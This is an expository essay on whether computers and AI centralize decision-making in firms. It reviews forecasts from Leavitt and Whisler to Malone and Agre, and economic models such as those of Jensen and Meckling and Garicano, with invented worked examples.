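# What past forecasts about computers and centralization teach about AI and the concentration of power

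## What does it mean to say that computers centralize power?

In the study of organizations, centralization means moving decisions from lower or local levels to the top or centre. Researchers have argued for more than sixty years about whether computers cause it. In *Information Technology and Work Organization*, Crowston and Malone (1987) traced the argument to a 1958 forecast that information technology would do away with middle managers, the people between top executives and first-line supervisors. They reviewed the studies published since then and found that researchers had defined centralization in various ways, and that the effect of the technology differed with the definition.

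Outside that literature the word has an even wider use. Someone who says that computers centralize power may mean any of the following:

- an organization keeps its computers in one place;
- people at the top of an organization make more of its decisions;
- an organization has changed the number of layers of managers between top and bottom;
- a few firms make most of the sales in an industry, which economists call market concentration;
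- a few people or organizations can decide matters for many others without effective checks, which is power concentration in the political sense.

The five can move separately, and sometimes in opposite directions, so a finding about one is weak evidence about the others.

### Where the machines stand

The people who ran computing departments at first argued mostly about hardware. Under a rule of thumb called Grosch's law, computing power rose with the square of a machine's cost, so a computer at twice the price did four times the work. This gave firms a good reason to buy one large computer. King (1984), in *Centralized vs. decentralized computing*, noted that firms which put their machines in one place usually put control of computing there too. Small, cheap computers then made it easier for other departments to argue for owning their own. King distinguished where equipment is located from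 who makes decisions, and thought that both sides often argued about cost when the real dispute was about control.

The location of a firm's computers is easy to measure. In *An Empirically Derived Taxonomy of Information Technology Structure*, Fiedler, Grover and Teng surveyed 313 firms and grouped them by how centralized their computer processing was, how well their systems supported communication and how far they shared resources. But where the computers are is a poor guide to who has authority. A bank can put a computer on every desk and have each one apply a lending rule that headquarters wrote. Another firm can own a single mainframe, use it for payroll and let every division set its own prices.

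### Who decides

The second meaning concerns decision rights, the recognised authority to decide matters such as hiring, prices or spending. *Recent Advances in the Empirics of Organizational Economics* (Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen, 2010) defines decentralization as the power of lower levels of a hierarchy relative to upper levels. To measure it, the three economists had interviewers telephone plant managers at almost 4,000 manufacturing firms in 12 countries, and published the results in *The Organization of Firms Across Countries* (2012).

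Interviewers asked how much a plant manager could invest without prior approval from headquarters. They also asked who really decided on hiring a permanent shop-floor worker, introducing a new product, and sales and marketing. They scored each of these three from 1, where headquarters made every decision, to 5, where the plant manager had complete power. The scores reflected practice as well as formal rules. A manager who needed headquarters to sign off on a hire, but had never been refused, scored 4. If headquarters agreed about 80% of the time, the score was 3. The economists then put all four answers on a common scale and averaged them.

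This is probably the most direct measure available, but it is still noisy. When the team interviewed a different manager at a different plant in 72 of the firms, the two scores had a correlation of only 0.513, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. The survey also measured only how authority was divided between plant and headquarters, in firms of 100 to 5,000 workers. If a plant manager takes decisions away from the foremen, the score stays the same, even though people on the shop floor have lost discretion.

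### Layers and spans

Counting managers is easier than finding out what they decide. Ewens and Giroud (2025), in *Corporate Hierarchy*, describe three ways to count the layers in a firm's hierarchy. Researchers can ask the firm or its consultants, which is accurate but covers few firms. They can sort jobs by official occupation codes, which in earlier studies never gave more than four layers. Or they can infer ranks from job moves. If people regularly move from job A to job B but seldom move back, B ranks above A, and if people move in both directions, the two jobs probably belong to the same layer. Ewens and Giroud applied this last method to the online résumés of about seven million employees at some 3,100 listed US companies and found an average of 9.5 layers. This is more than four partly because these companies are large and partly because the occupation codes limit how many layers can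 be counted.

The résumé method has its own limitations. The résumés covered about half the official headcount at the median company, and Ewens and Giroud dropped several industries with many part-time workers or few online profiles. They counted layers only in the largest connected group of jobs in each company, so they could have missed a separate division with a quite different hierarchy.

A related measure is the span of control, the number of people who report directly to one manager. Rajan and Wulf (2003), in *The Flattening Firm*, found that chief executives of large US firms had gained direct reports over time, while the number of levels between them and their division heads had fallen. They interpreted this as delegation, and noted that division heads who moved closer to the top also received higher pay and larger long-term incentives. The higher pay is evidence of a real change,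 but the counts would look the same if a chief executive had removed the intermediate managers to make more decisions personally. Firms can also bring back the jobs they remove under different titles. Crowston and Malone mention a firm that used a computer conferencing system to help eliminate a level of its hierarchy, then created central specialist posts at the same grade, so total employment hardly changed.

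### Markets and politics

Researchers usually measure market concentration by the top-four share, which is the combined sales of the four largest firms divided by the sales of the whole industry. The result depends heavily on where they draw the industry's boundaries. For example, four grocery chains may hold a modest share of national sales while most towns have only one supermarket. The top-four share also doesn't show who makes decisions inside the four firms.

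Political power has no comparable ratio, so political scientists commonly ask experts on a country to rate how much courts, legislatures, elections and the press constrain its rulers. These ratings depend on judgement, and they measure public institutions better than private influence, such as a minister's dependence on one company for data or money.

### Formal and real authority

All of the measures of decision-making share one difficulty, which is that the person with the right to decide may not determine what happens. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) call the right to decide formal authority and effective control over decisions real authority, and they model how different people can hold the two.

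In the model a superior and a subordinate look for a project. The superior learns which projects are good with probability E, and the subordinate does so with probability e. Both can raise their chances by working harder at it. A superior who is informed picks the project she prefers. One who is not informed accepts the subordinate's proposal, because choosing blindly could be worse. Her expected payoff is

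EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E)

where B is the profit from her favourite project, α is the fraction of that profit she can expect from the subordinate's favourite, and g(E) is the cost of informing herself. The middle term is the subordinate's real authority at work. Suppose that E is 0.2 and e is 0.8. The superior then chooses for herself 20% of the time, the subordinate's proposal goes through 64% of the time, and in the remaining 16% neither knows enough to act. The superior keeps the right to overrule throughout. Overload, urgent deadlines and a wide span of control all push real authority downward, since each leaves the superior less able to check.

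Recommendation software can shift real authority away from the person who formally makes the decision. A shop manager may have the final say on an order while a system at headquarters supplies the forecast and the proposed quantity. If the manager always accepts the proposal, real authority has moved to whoever decided how the system should weigh empty shelves against wasted food. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI, arguing that a system that selects the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even where managers still approve the decisions.

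Researchers can observe how often people accept a system's advice. *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* covers perishable goods at an upmarket European chain whose staff could override an automated ordering system. Where the product had not recently run out, staff left 7,423 of 9,361 proposals unchanged, or 79%. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, studied managers at the fashion retailer Zara who used a recommendation system to help set clearance prices for each country. In countries with franchised shops, managers at first followed it only 46.4% of the time. Adherence rose by 9.5 percentage points after Zara changed the screen to display expected revenue with a reference point beside it, although nobody's formal rights had changed. Van Donselaar and colleagues (2010), in *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*,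 found that store managers in a supermarket chain also consistently modified automated advice.

However, the rate at which people accept a system's recommendations overstates how much they defer to it. A manager who would have ordered twelve crates anyway has not deferred to a system that recommends twelve. Cases where the person and the system disagree are more informative. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) therefore proposes checking whether frontline workers may act on an AI recommendation by themselves, whether the output goes to them or to their supervisor, and whether the firm has a procedure for settling disputes between person and system. Obedience also doesn't establish trust, since an employer can require staff to follow a system they distrust, as *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) points out.

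### An invented example: a chain of 100 shops

A hypothetical grocery chain has 100 shops, and each shop manager decides what to order. Ten area managers supervise ten shops each. Two regional managers at headquarters supervise the area managers, approve large orders, and report to an operations director. The chain then puts scanners and a small computer in every shop and moves all stock ordering to software that headquarters runs. The regional managers no longer have orders to approve, so the chain abolishes their two posts.

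| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Computers | Headquarters only | Headquarters and all 100 shops |
| Who sets a shop's order | The shop manager | Headquarters, through its software |
| Levels from shop manager to director | 4 | 3 |
| People reporting to the director | 2 | 10 |
| Share of grocery sales | 10% | 9%, 10% or 12% |

Decisions have moved to headquarters even though the computers are spread across the shops. A researcher who had only the organization chart would see fewer layers of management and more managers reporting directly to the top, a pattern that Rajan and Wulf interpreted as delegation. The shop managers would describe the change differently, because they have lost the most important choice they had. If headquarters let them override the software, they would keep formal authority, but the researcher would need the record of overrides to judge how much real authority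 they still had.

The last row has three possible entries because the reorganization alone does not determine the chain's market share. The software may cut waste, allow lower prices and draw customers, raising the chain's share to 12%. It may miss what a seaside shop needs on a hot weekend and lose customers. Or rivals may buy similar software, so that everyone's costs fall and market shares stay the same. Even if the chain gains share, measured market concentration may not rise. Suppose the chain is the fifth largest, behind rivals with 25%, 20%, 15% and 13%. If it takes its two extra points from independent grocers, the top-four share stays at 73%. If it takes one point from the fourth-largest chain, the top-four share falls to 72%.

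The change gives the director no political power over people who neither work for the chain nor deal with it.

### From the firm to the state

In many warnings about computers, the first kind of change nevertheless leads to the last. Brynjolfsson and Benzell (2018), in *The Centralization of Information and Authority in the Digital Economy*, make most of this argument in one sentence, saying that centralized information makes it easier to centralize decision-making authority, and thereby facilitates inequality, corruption or even totalitarianism. For firms, the argument has four steps.

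1. Headquarters obtains information that only local people used to have, and takes over their decisions.
2. Firms that do this outgrow their rivals, until a few of them dominate their industries.
3. The people who control those firms turn their economic position into influence over government.
4. Courts, voters, legislatures and competitors fail to check that influence.

Decision rights and override records provide evidence for the first step, but establishing the second requires sales data and a reason to think that centralized decisions caused the growth. Brynjolfsson and Benzell offer a simple model of how centralized information can bring economic power. A wholesaler and a retailer each put in effort, and at first they split the revenue equally because each knows something the other needs. Then technology gives the wholesaler everything the retailer knows about local demand. Total revenue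 doubles, from 1/4 to 1/2, because the wholesaler can now contract for the efficient amount of work. The retailer still earns 1/8 but works twice as hard for it, so its gain after subtracting the cost of effort falls from 3/32 to zero. Power shifts to the wholesaler because the model assumes that the retailer has no essential knowledge left. Whether the market share of the four largest wholesalers also rises depends on how many other wholesalers have the same technology.

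Changes in markets can also cause changes in hierarchies. *The Flattening Firm and Product Market Competition* (Guadalupe and Wulf, 2008) found that stronger competition led large US firms to cut positions between the chief executive and division managers, and to have more people report directly to the chief executive. So a study that finds flat hierarchies and changing markets together has not shown which caused the other.

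The third and fourth steps are political, and data on firms cannot establish them. That requires evidence that large firms obtained decisions they would not otherwise have got, and that the institutions meant to stop them failed to do so. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* is similarly careful about machine authority in the workplace. It says such practices may spread to other parts of social life, but that empirical research is needed to determine how far.

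A government can also skip the first three steps by using computers itself, to keep tax files or watch its opponents, even in a country with no large private firms. Evidence about this possibility has to come from studying governments, so a finding that computers gave shop or plant managers more discretion would not rule it out.

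## What did people predict computers would do to organizations?

Harold Leavitt, a psychologist who taught industrial administration, and Thomas Whisler, a management scholar, made the 1958 forecast to which Crowston and Malone traced the argument. They published it that November in *Harvard Business Review* as "Management in the 1980's". Large American companies were installing their first computers to do routine clerical and production work. Management writers at the time favoured "participative" management, in which subordinates share in decisions. Leavitt and Whisler thought the new technology would often push firms away from it.

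### Leavitt and Whisler: decisions move to the top

Leavitt and Whisler used the term "information technology" for a combination of three things:

- high-speed computers, and other techniques for processing large amounts of information quickly;
- statistical and mathematical methods for making decisions, such as operations research, which can be used to calculate the cheapest production schedule or the right amount of stock;
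- computer programs that simulate higher-order thinking.

They described simulated thinking as still to come, with few clear applications. Some researchers thought it was close. In 1957, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two pioneers of artificial intelligence, announced that machines that think, learn and create already existed (statement reproduced in Conversable Economist's *1957*, 2020). They expected such machines to handle, within a "visible future", the whole range of problems people had applied their minds to.

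Operations research could handle only decisions that people could reduce to systematic calculation. Klahr and Leavitt, in *Tasks, Organization Structures, and Computer Programs*, quote a 1958 article in which Simon and Newell said that computers would soon handle the core of managerial work, the exercise of judgement and intuition. Computers would do this with heuristic programs, which make good but fallible guesses to cut a problem down to a manageable size. If such programs worked, a middle manager's experience would no longer be a reason to leave decisions to that manager.

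Leavitt and Whisler made four predictions about medium-sized and large firms:

1. The boundary between planning work and carrying it out would move upward. Industrial engineers had already taken planning away from hourly workers, and new specialists, such as operations researchers, would now take it away from many middle managers. Rules would govern more of those managers' daily decisions.
2. Large industrial firms would recentralize, and top managers would do an even larger share of the innovating and planning.
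3. Middle management would split. Some of its jobs would lose status and pay because they would need less skill and autonomy, while others would move up into the top group.
4. The line between the top and the middle would become clearer and harder to cross, much like the existing line between hourly workers and their supervisors.

They compared the future organization chart to a football balanced on the point of a church bell. The football was the top group, where executives and researchers would work out problems together. The bell was everyone below, whose work the top group would largely plan.

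The prediction of recentralization depended on an explanation of why firms had decentralized. Leavitt and Whisler called much of that decentralization "negatively motivated". In their view, top managers had delegated authority out of necessity rather than because they thought local people would use it better. Their firms had grown too large and too technically complex for them to follow, and they could not build the communication systems that central control needed. Better information technology would remove this obstacle, and with it much of the reason to delegate.

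Leavitt and Whisler acknowledged that decentralization also trained future executives and encouraged people to cooperate. But they expected top managers to be at least as interested in controlling the middle of the organization. Their precedent was Taylorism, the practice of studying manual jobs and prescribing how workers should do them. Taylorism had given middle managers control over the shop floor, and information technology would give top managers the same kind of control over the middle.

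Five years later, Leavitt (1963) looked 10 to 15 years ahead in *The Manager of Tomorrow*, a talk to training directors, and still expected more information to collect in central places. Managers would therefore make fewer scattered decisions and more big ones. They would also learn the results sooner, which would help them improve but make their failures easier to see.

In the talk, however, Leavitt also predicted a larger role for some people lower in the organization. His example was the operator of an automated power plant, who might control a large part of the equipment. This gave the operator more influence than before, but also a heavier and more worrying responsibility. Leavitt also expected organizations to become more fluid, especially in research and higher management, while routine production kept a more consistent structure.

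### Simon and Anshen: which decisions can a machine make?

In his 1960 essay "The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?", Simon examined the kinds of decisions managers make. He expected that well within 25 years machines would be technically able to replace people in every function of an organization. How far firms actually replaced people would depend on comparative advantage, meaning which tasks were relatively cheaper for machines to do and which for people.

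*The Impact of EDP on Management Organization and Managerial Work* (Myers, 1965), an early review of research on electronic data processing, quotes the essay's distinction between programmed and unprogrammed decisions. Programmed decisions, such as reordering a standard part when stock runs low, are routine and well structured, so a procedure can settle them. Unprogrammed decisions, such as whether to launch a product line or how to approach a labour negotiation, come up once and have no ready procedure. Most decisions lie in between. Simon thought decisions tended to be less programmed at higher ranks, so a factory manager's would be more programmed, on average, than a president's.

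If machines take over the most programmed decisions first, managers in factories and departments will lose more of their work than executives will. Myers reports that Jay Forrester, an MIT engineer who built computer models of companies, saw many middle-management tasks as programmed work of this kind, managerial only in name and more like steps on a production line for information. He expected the key manager of the future to be an "enterprise designer" who would work out how information and decision rules at many points in the firm combined to produce results.

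Klahr and Leavitt, writing in about 1966, explained why automating a task could remove supervisors as well as clerks. Before computers, a large manufacturer needed many people to calculate its payroll, and others to assign the work, check it and pass it on. Similarly, in a computer program, subprograms do the calculations, and an "executive program" selects which of them runs next, checks for errors and combines the results. A firm that buys the program therefore replaces a small hierarchy. They expected a spurt of new information systems, followed a few years later by a spurt of heuristic programs that could change upper management in the way earlier programs had changed the levels below.

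Melvin Anshen, a business professor, discussed managers and computers in "The Manager and the Black Box", which *Harvard Business Review* published in late 1960. In a later essay, which Myers summarizes, Anshen listed the kinds of decision that resist programming:

- finding the problems that need solving, and ranking them;
- choosing specific targets, such as a level of sales or profit;
- working out how to carry a decision out, including how to get results through other people and encourage innovation in a conservative organization.

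Anshen also expected human factors to slow the adoption of computers. Firms tended to plan a new system only as a way to process information, and then had difficulties with people's motives, group pressures and conflicting goals. As managers came to understand these difficulties, they would introduce computers more cautiously.

It is less clear which way Anshen thought authority would move. A reading list in MIT Sloan Management Review's *IT in the 1990s* groups Anshen's 1960 article with works on centralization. But Anshen's list of decisions that are hard to program only separates people's work from machines' work. A firm could leave all of these decisions to its president or expect every department head to find problems and set targets.

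### Burlingame: computers can support decentralization

John Burlingame answered the centralization forecasts in "Information Technology and Decentralization" (*Harvard Business Review*, November 1961). He argued that a firm could use computers to support local decision-making. Myers links this argument to a hope others expressed in 1965, that the next generation of machines would let firms reinforce decentralization and draw on the creative talents of many more employees.

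The machines they had in mind used time-sharing, which gives people in different places almost immediate access to one large computer. A connection that sends a branch's figures to headquarters can also send the whole company's figures to the branch. A branch manager who can see stock levels and orders across the firm has less need to ask headquarters what to do. Bernard Muller-Thym, whom Myers also quotes, pictured an organization in which people at any point of decision could reach almost any other point without going up and down a chain of command.

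Leavitt and Whisler agreed with Burlingame that computers would make more information available, but not about who would get it or what top managers would want to do with it. By 1970, *Computerized Management Information Systems and Organizational Structures* (Zannetos and Sertel) could describe the literature as a full spectrum of arguments.

### Drucker: fewer managers, more specialists

In *The Coming of the New Organization* (1988), Peter Drucker, the best-known management writer of his time, again predicted a large cut in middle management. He wrote that by 2008 the typical large business would have fewer than half as many levels of management as in 1988, and no more than a third as many managers.

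Drucker reasoned that whole layers of managers acted as "relays", passing on and amplifying the faint signals that travelled through a traditional company, without making decisions or leading anyone. He described a large American defence contractor that asked what information its top managers needed, where it came from and how it reached them. It found that perhaps 6 of its 14 layers of management existed only because nobody had asked these questions before.

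So far this is close to Leavitt and Whisler's forecast. But they placed the analysts in the top group, while Drucker expected knowledge to be mainly in operations, held by specialists who would direct themselves. Headquarters would need few specialists, and the number of staff who only advised or coordinated would fall drastically. Much of the work would move from departments to teams with a particular task, such as taking a drug from research to the market.

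Drucker also gave reasons that had little to do with computers. Knowledge workers were replacing manual and clerical workers, and they resisted command and control. Large businesses also had to innovate more. He considered information technology the most important pressure, partly because it made analysis much faster. A proper study of a capital investment needed at least six calculations, such as the expected return and the cost of failure. These had once taken years of clerical labour, but anyone with a spreadsheet could now do them in a few hours.

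Drucker's models for the new organization were hospitals, orchestras and the British civil service in India. In a hospital of about 400 beds, the heads of some 60 specialties practise their own specialty and report directly to the top. In an orchestra, several hundred players work directly under one conductor. The conductor can direct the French horn player even without knowing how to play the horn, because both have the same score. Drucker argued that businesses would need clear common goals to serve as their score, and regular feedback so that people could correct their own work.

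Drucker used the administration of India to show that an organization could be flat without advanced technology if information went to the people who needed it. In his account, fewer than 1,000 officials ran the subcontinent, and each provincial secretary had at least 100 district officers reporting to him. Every month each district officer wrote down what he had expected to happen, what had happened and why the two differed, and the secretary replied in full. For the first hundred years they worked without a telegraph.

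He expected the change to cause problems. Specialists would have few management posts to be promoted into, and companies would lose the jobs in which they had trained and tested future executives. To replace that training, companies might have to split into autonomous units or hire their leaders from smaller firms.

### Malone: first up, then down

Thomas Malone, who wrote the 1987 review with Crowston, later proposed that falling communication costs could centralize decisions for a while and then decentralize them. His 1997 article for managers, *Is Empowerment Just a Fad?* in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes three stages. When communication is expensive, isolated people decide for themselves, as most people in villages and towns did for much of history. When it becomes cheaper, firms bring information together and decide centrally, as large corporations did in the twentieth century.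 When it becomes cheaper still, local people can have the wider information too, and decisions move back to them.

The model behind the stages is in Wyner and Malone (1996), in *Cowboys or Commanders*. They called isolated local deciders "cowboys", central ones "commanders" and connected local ones "cyber-cowboys". Each arrangement brings the organization a profit of

Uv − Lc + R

where v is the potential value of information from elsewhere, U is the share of that value the arrangement captures, L is the amount of communication it needs, c is the cost of each unit of communication, and R covers everything else, including motivation. Cowboys use no outside information, so U and L are both zero. Commanders and cyber-cowboys both capture the full value, so U is 1. Cyber-cowboys have a higher L, because information has to reach many people instead of one centre.

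Invented numbers can show how the stages follow. Suppose outside information is worth 10, and commanders need 1 unit of communication while cyber-cowboys need 3. Suppose also that R is 0 for cowboys, −2 for commanders and −1 for cyber-cowboys, who care more about decisions they make themselves. Profit is then 0 for cowboys, 8 − c for commanders and 9 − 3c for cyber-cowboys.

| Cost of a unit of communication | Cowboys | Commanders | Cyber-cowboys | Best arrangement |
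|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | −2 | −21 | Cowboys |
| 2 | 0 | 6 | 3 | Commanders |
| 0.2 | 0 | 7.8 | 8.4 | Cyber-cowboys |

Not every decision passes through all three stages. If outside information is worth only 2 in this example, commanders are never the best choice, and the decision goes straight from cowboys to cyber-cowboys once c falls below one third. If it is worth only 0.5, cowboys remain the best choice even when communication is free. Cyber-cowboys can beat commanders only if they have a higher R, because otherwise they capture the same value and communicate more. Wyner and Malone thought cyber-cowboys might not have a higher R in the Mrs. Fields shops, where many workers were young and unskilled.

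Wyner and Malone therefore expected the full sequence for local decisions that outside information would significantly improve, provided that local people also had important knowledge that was hard to pass on or became noticeably more committed and creative with more autonomy. They thought many important decisions met this test. Their retail example was Wal-Mart, which had centralized many decisions that small shop owners used to make, then began letting its store managers set the prices of 500 to 600 items to match local competitors.

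The model isolates the effect of communication costs. Wyner and Malone listed many other influences on who decides, including trust, regulation, national culture and the existing distribution of power, and they expected their prediction to hold only if these did not outweigh that effect. They set no date for the final stage, but suggested that decentralized decision-making could be one of the main economic themes of the next century. Malone (2004) went further, suggesting that greater freedom at work might matter as much to business as the change to democracy had to governments.

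### Agre: operations spread out, the centre gains power

Philip Agre, who studied information and society at the University of California, Los Angeles, questioned the idea that decentralized decisions mean a weaker centre. He did so in 1994 in *The Network Observer*, an online newsletter, in a passage kept in the Elon/Pew Predictions Database. He was responding to the popular belief that computer networks break down hierarchies in companies and governments by letting people communicate sideways. He compared this belief to Adam Smith's picture of the market as a network of artisans and entrepreneurs, with hardly any large corporations.

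Agre thought the evidence, "such as it is", pointed mostly the other way. Networks decentralized operational decisions while increasing the power of corporate central management. In the invented grocery chain, for example, headquarters could let shop managers order stock again and use the network to check each shop's waste and profit every evening. The managers would make more decisions than before, but headquarters would still set their targets and would know much sooner whom to replace.

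The table lists the forecasts by date. Direction refers to where decisions were expected to move.

| Forecast | Date | Mechanism assumed | Direction | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leavitt and Whisler | 1958 | Computers and analysts take over middle managers' planning | Up | The 1980s |
| Simon | 1960 | Programs take over routine decisions | From managers to machines | 1985 |
| Anshen | 1960 | Programs take routine decisions; people keep goals, priorities and implementation | Unclear | — |
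| Burlingame | 1961 | Computers support local decision-makers | Down | — |
| Leavitt | 1963 | Information collects in central places | Up, with bigger jobs for some operators | 10 to 15 years |
| Drucker | 1988 | Better information makes "relay" managers unnecessary | Down, to specialists | 2008 |
| Agre | 1994 | Networks spread operations while strengthening central management | Operations down, power up | Already under way |
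| Malone | 1997 | Communication keeps getting cheaper | Up, then down | The twenty-first century |

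## Why might cheaper information move decisions up, or down?

Leavitt and Whisler expected computers to move decisions up, while Burlingame thought computers could support people lower down. Both forecasts started from the fact that computers make information cheaper. Economists have described several ways cheaper information can change who decides, and these can move decisions up or down.

### Hayek: what people on the spot know

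The best-known argument for leaving decisions to local people predates the business computer. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) answered economists who thought a central board could plan a whole economy. He accepted that well-chosen experts might hold the best scientific knowledge. But he thought an economy also depends on knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which machine is idle, whose skills an employer is wasting, or which cargo ship is about to sail half empty.

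Hayek gave two reasons why people could not just report this knowledge to the board. The first is that the board would receive it as statistics, which add together things that differ in place and quality. A report that ships have 4,000 tonnes of unused space this month would not help a merchant find space for a cargo in Lisbon on Tuesday. The second is that circumstances keep changing. A board could make a plan and leave it alone for years only if everything went as expected. In practice, people have to make new arrangements every day, for example when one supplier fails to deliver and another steps in.

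Hayek thought that people on the spot need more than local knowledge. They also need to know how their decisions fit with events elsewhere, and he argued that they can learn most of this from prices. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and manufacturers use less of it without needing to know whether a mine has closed or someone has discovered a new use for the metal.

Computers could therefore weaken Hayek's case for local decisions by making local knowledge easier to send to the centre. They could also strengthen it in the way Burlingame expected, by giving local people more information about what is happening elsewhere.

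### Jensen and Meckling: balancing two costs

In *Specific and General Knowledge, and Organizational Structure* (1992), Jensen and Meckling applied this reasoning to firms. They noted that Hayek never mentioned the cost of moving knowledge, although his argument depends on it. They called knowledge "specific" if it is expensive to transfer and "general" if it is cheap. They counted knowledge as transferred only if the recipient understood it well enough to act on it, so buying a physics textbook would not by itself count.

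Some facts are easy to state but hard to pass on in practice, because nobody knows beforehand which ones will matter. Suppose headquarters loses a contract because it did not know that a customer's purchasing manager never signs anything in August. The local sales office could have explained this in one sentence, but to be sure of including it, the office would have had to report hundreds of similar quirks, most of which headquarters would never use.

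Specific knowledge exists at every level of a firm. A machine operator knows the quirks of one machine, while the chief financial officer may know best how the firm should raise money.

In a market, someone who knows how to make good use of an asset can buy it. Employees usually cannot buy and sell their decision rights. An operator may run a machine but may not sell it and keep the money. Senior managers therefore have to assign decisions, and Jensen and Meckling described this as a balance between two costs:

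- the cost of poor information, which is what the firm spends on getting knowledge to the decision-maker, plus what it loses through decisions made without that knowledge;
- agency cost, which is what the firm spends on incentives and checks for people whose aims differ from the chief executive's, plus what it loses when these don't work.

As a decision moves down the hierarchy, agency cost rises, while the cost of poor information falls until the decision reaches the people with the relevant knowledge. The best level is the one with the lowest combined cost. Even there, the firm will make some bad decisions because the people deciding lack information, and others because their goals differ from the firm's.

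Suppose a chain of shops has to choose who sets its fresh food prices. The table gives invented yearly costs in thousands of dollars. Each sum lists the cost of poor information first and the agency cost second.

| Situation | Headquarters | Regional office | Shop | Cheapest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before computers | 12 + 0 = 12 | 6 + 3 = 9 | 4 + 7 = 11 | Regional office |
| Headquarters receives shops' sales data | 4 + 0 = 4 | 6 + 3 = 9 | 4 + 7 = 11 | Headquarters |
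| Shops receive headquarters' market data | 12 + 0 = 12 | 6 + 3 = 9 | 1 + 7 = 8 | Shop |
| Headquarters measures shops' results better | 12 + 0 = 12 | 6 + 1 = 7 | 4 + 2 = 6 | Shop |
| Headquarters receives sales data and measures results better | 4 + 0 = 4 | 6 + 1 = 7 | 4 + 2 = 6 | Headquarters |

In the last row the computer has lowered both kinds of cost, and headquarters should set the prices. That result depends on how useful the sales data are. If the data cut headquarters' cost of poor information only from 12 to 9, the totals become 9, 7 and 6, and the shops should set the prices.

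Jensen and Meckling therefore called the effect of information technology on decentralization "ambiguous", and gave an example of each direction. Mrs. Fields Cookies headquarters used detailed information from its shops to send them daily, and even hourly, instructions. The department-store chain J.C. Penney installed satellite television so that its buyers in New York could show goods to store managers, who then chose what would suit local tastes. Both examples come from 1987 press articles and are illustrations of the theory more than tests of it.

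Computers can also turn specific knowledge into general knowledge. An empty seat on a flight is like the empty space on Hayek's cargo ship, but airline reservation systems made information about seats cheap to collect and send. Jensen and Meckling credited these systems with giving United and American Airlines a major competitive advantage. Seats are easy to record because each is either sold or unsold, but a shop manager's reasons for thinking that a regular customer is about to go elsewhere are much harder to record.

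Other changes can move decisions at the same time. Jensen and Meckling expected more government regulation to favour centralization, because the headquarters staff who deal with the regulator acquire specific knowledge. They expected growth to favour decentralization if it raised the cost of poor information faster than it raised agency costs. So if a firm buys computers while growing quickly, it will be hard to tell which change moved its decisions.

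### Garicano: who solves which problems?

In *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000), the economist Luis Garicano modelled a whole hierarchy rather than a single decision. He treated knowledge as the ability to solve the problems that come up at work. Everyone in the model wants the same thing, so there are no agency costs.

Each worker meets one problem per period. Workers who know the solution produce output, and the others ask a manager. A manager who can't solve the problem passes it to a higher manager. In the best arrangement, workers learn to solve the common problems and managers learn the rarer ones. If a firm did the reverse, managers would spend their days repeating the same few answers. Swapping what workers and managers know would then greatly reduce the time spent on questions without changing the cost of training.

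The chain of managers is useful because workers can't tell who knows the answer. In *Knowledge-Based Hierarchies*, Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg (2014) explain that this kind of hierarchy arises when it is very hard to match problems with the people who can solve them. If workers knew which expert could solve each problem, they could go straight to that expert.

The model gives a simple formula for the span of control. Let

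- n be the number of workers per manager;
- h be the fraction of a manager's period that one question takes up;
- p be the share of problems that workers cannot solve and pass up.

A manager's n workers send np questions per period, and these take up hnp of the manager's time. A manager who is fully occupied has hnp = 1, so

n = 1 / (hp)

The manager spends time h even on questions she cannot answer, because she has to understand a question before she can tell whether she can answer it.

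The table applies the formula to an invented firm with 1,000 workers, who meet 1,000 problems per period.

| | h | p | Workers per manager | Managers | Problems passed up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 0.1 | 20% | 50 | 20 | 200 |
| Workers learn to solve 90% themselves | 0.1 | 10% | 100 | 10 | 100 |
| Questions become cheaper and workers learn less | 0.05 | 40% | 50 | 20 | 400 |

When workers learn more, they settle more of the problems themselves, so the firm needs half as many managers, though each manager still answers ten questions per period. When questions take less effort, managers make twice as many of the decisions as they did at first.

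Workers learn less in that case because training becomes a worse investment. Suppose a fault accounts for 2% of a worker's problems, and a manager's time costs $5,000 per period. If h is 0.1, a worker who cannot fix the fault uses up 0.02 × 0.1 × $5,000, or $10, of the manager's time per period. If h falls to 0.05 because questions become cheaper, the worker uses up $5. Training that costs $7 per worker per period is therefore worth buying when h is 0.1, but not when it is 0.05.

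Whether cheaper information moves decisions up or down depends partly on the kind of technology. Information technology that helps workers find answers themselves, such as a searchable repair manual, tends to move decisions down, while communication technology that makes it easier to ask a manager, such as email, tends to move them up. Researchers later tested this distinction with data on firms.

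The example also shows why the span of control is poor evidence about who decides. The firm has 50 workers per manager at first, and again after questions become easier to ask and workers' training changes, although the share of problems that managers receive has doubled. Before the training changes, the span is 1/(0.05 × 0.2), or 100. The span is also 100 when workers learn more, so an organization chart could not distinguish these two cases.

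When one manager has a very large number of direct reports, most of their help may come from elsewhere. Wyner and Malone mention a brokerage firm, Edward D. Jones, whose 3,100 sales representatives all reported to the national head of sales. If the head of sales spent 2,000 hours a year only answering questions, each representative would get about 39 minutes. The representatives called headquarters often and downloaded product information from its computers, so other people or systems must have provided nearly all the help.

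Two recent models extend this reasoning to AI. *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (2026) assumes that each worker needs some supervision that technology cannot reduce. If this takes 1% of a manager's time per worker, no manager can have more than 100 workers, however little time their questions take. In *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025), the span can first narrow and then widen as AI takes over more of the workers' tasks. Garicano's formula suggests one way the span could narrow. If workers get through twice as many problems with AI but still refer 20% of them to their manager, they ask twice as many questions, and the span falls from 50 to 25.

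Pay can also change when it becomes easier to ask for help. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg argue that the most knowledgeable managers can then lead larger teams and earn much more, while workers' pay becomes more equal because their own knowledge matters less. Knowledge at the top can therefore become more valuable even if formal decision rights stay the same.

### Monitoring can support delegation or replace it

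In Garicano's model, managers hear only about the problems workers bring to them. But computers also let managers see things nobody chose to report.

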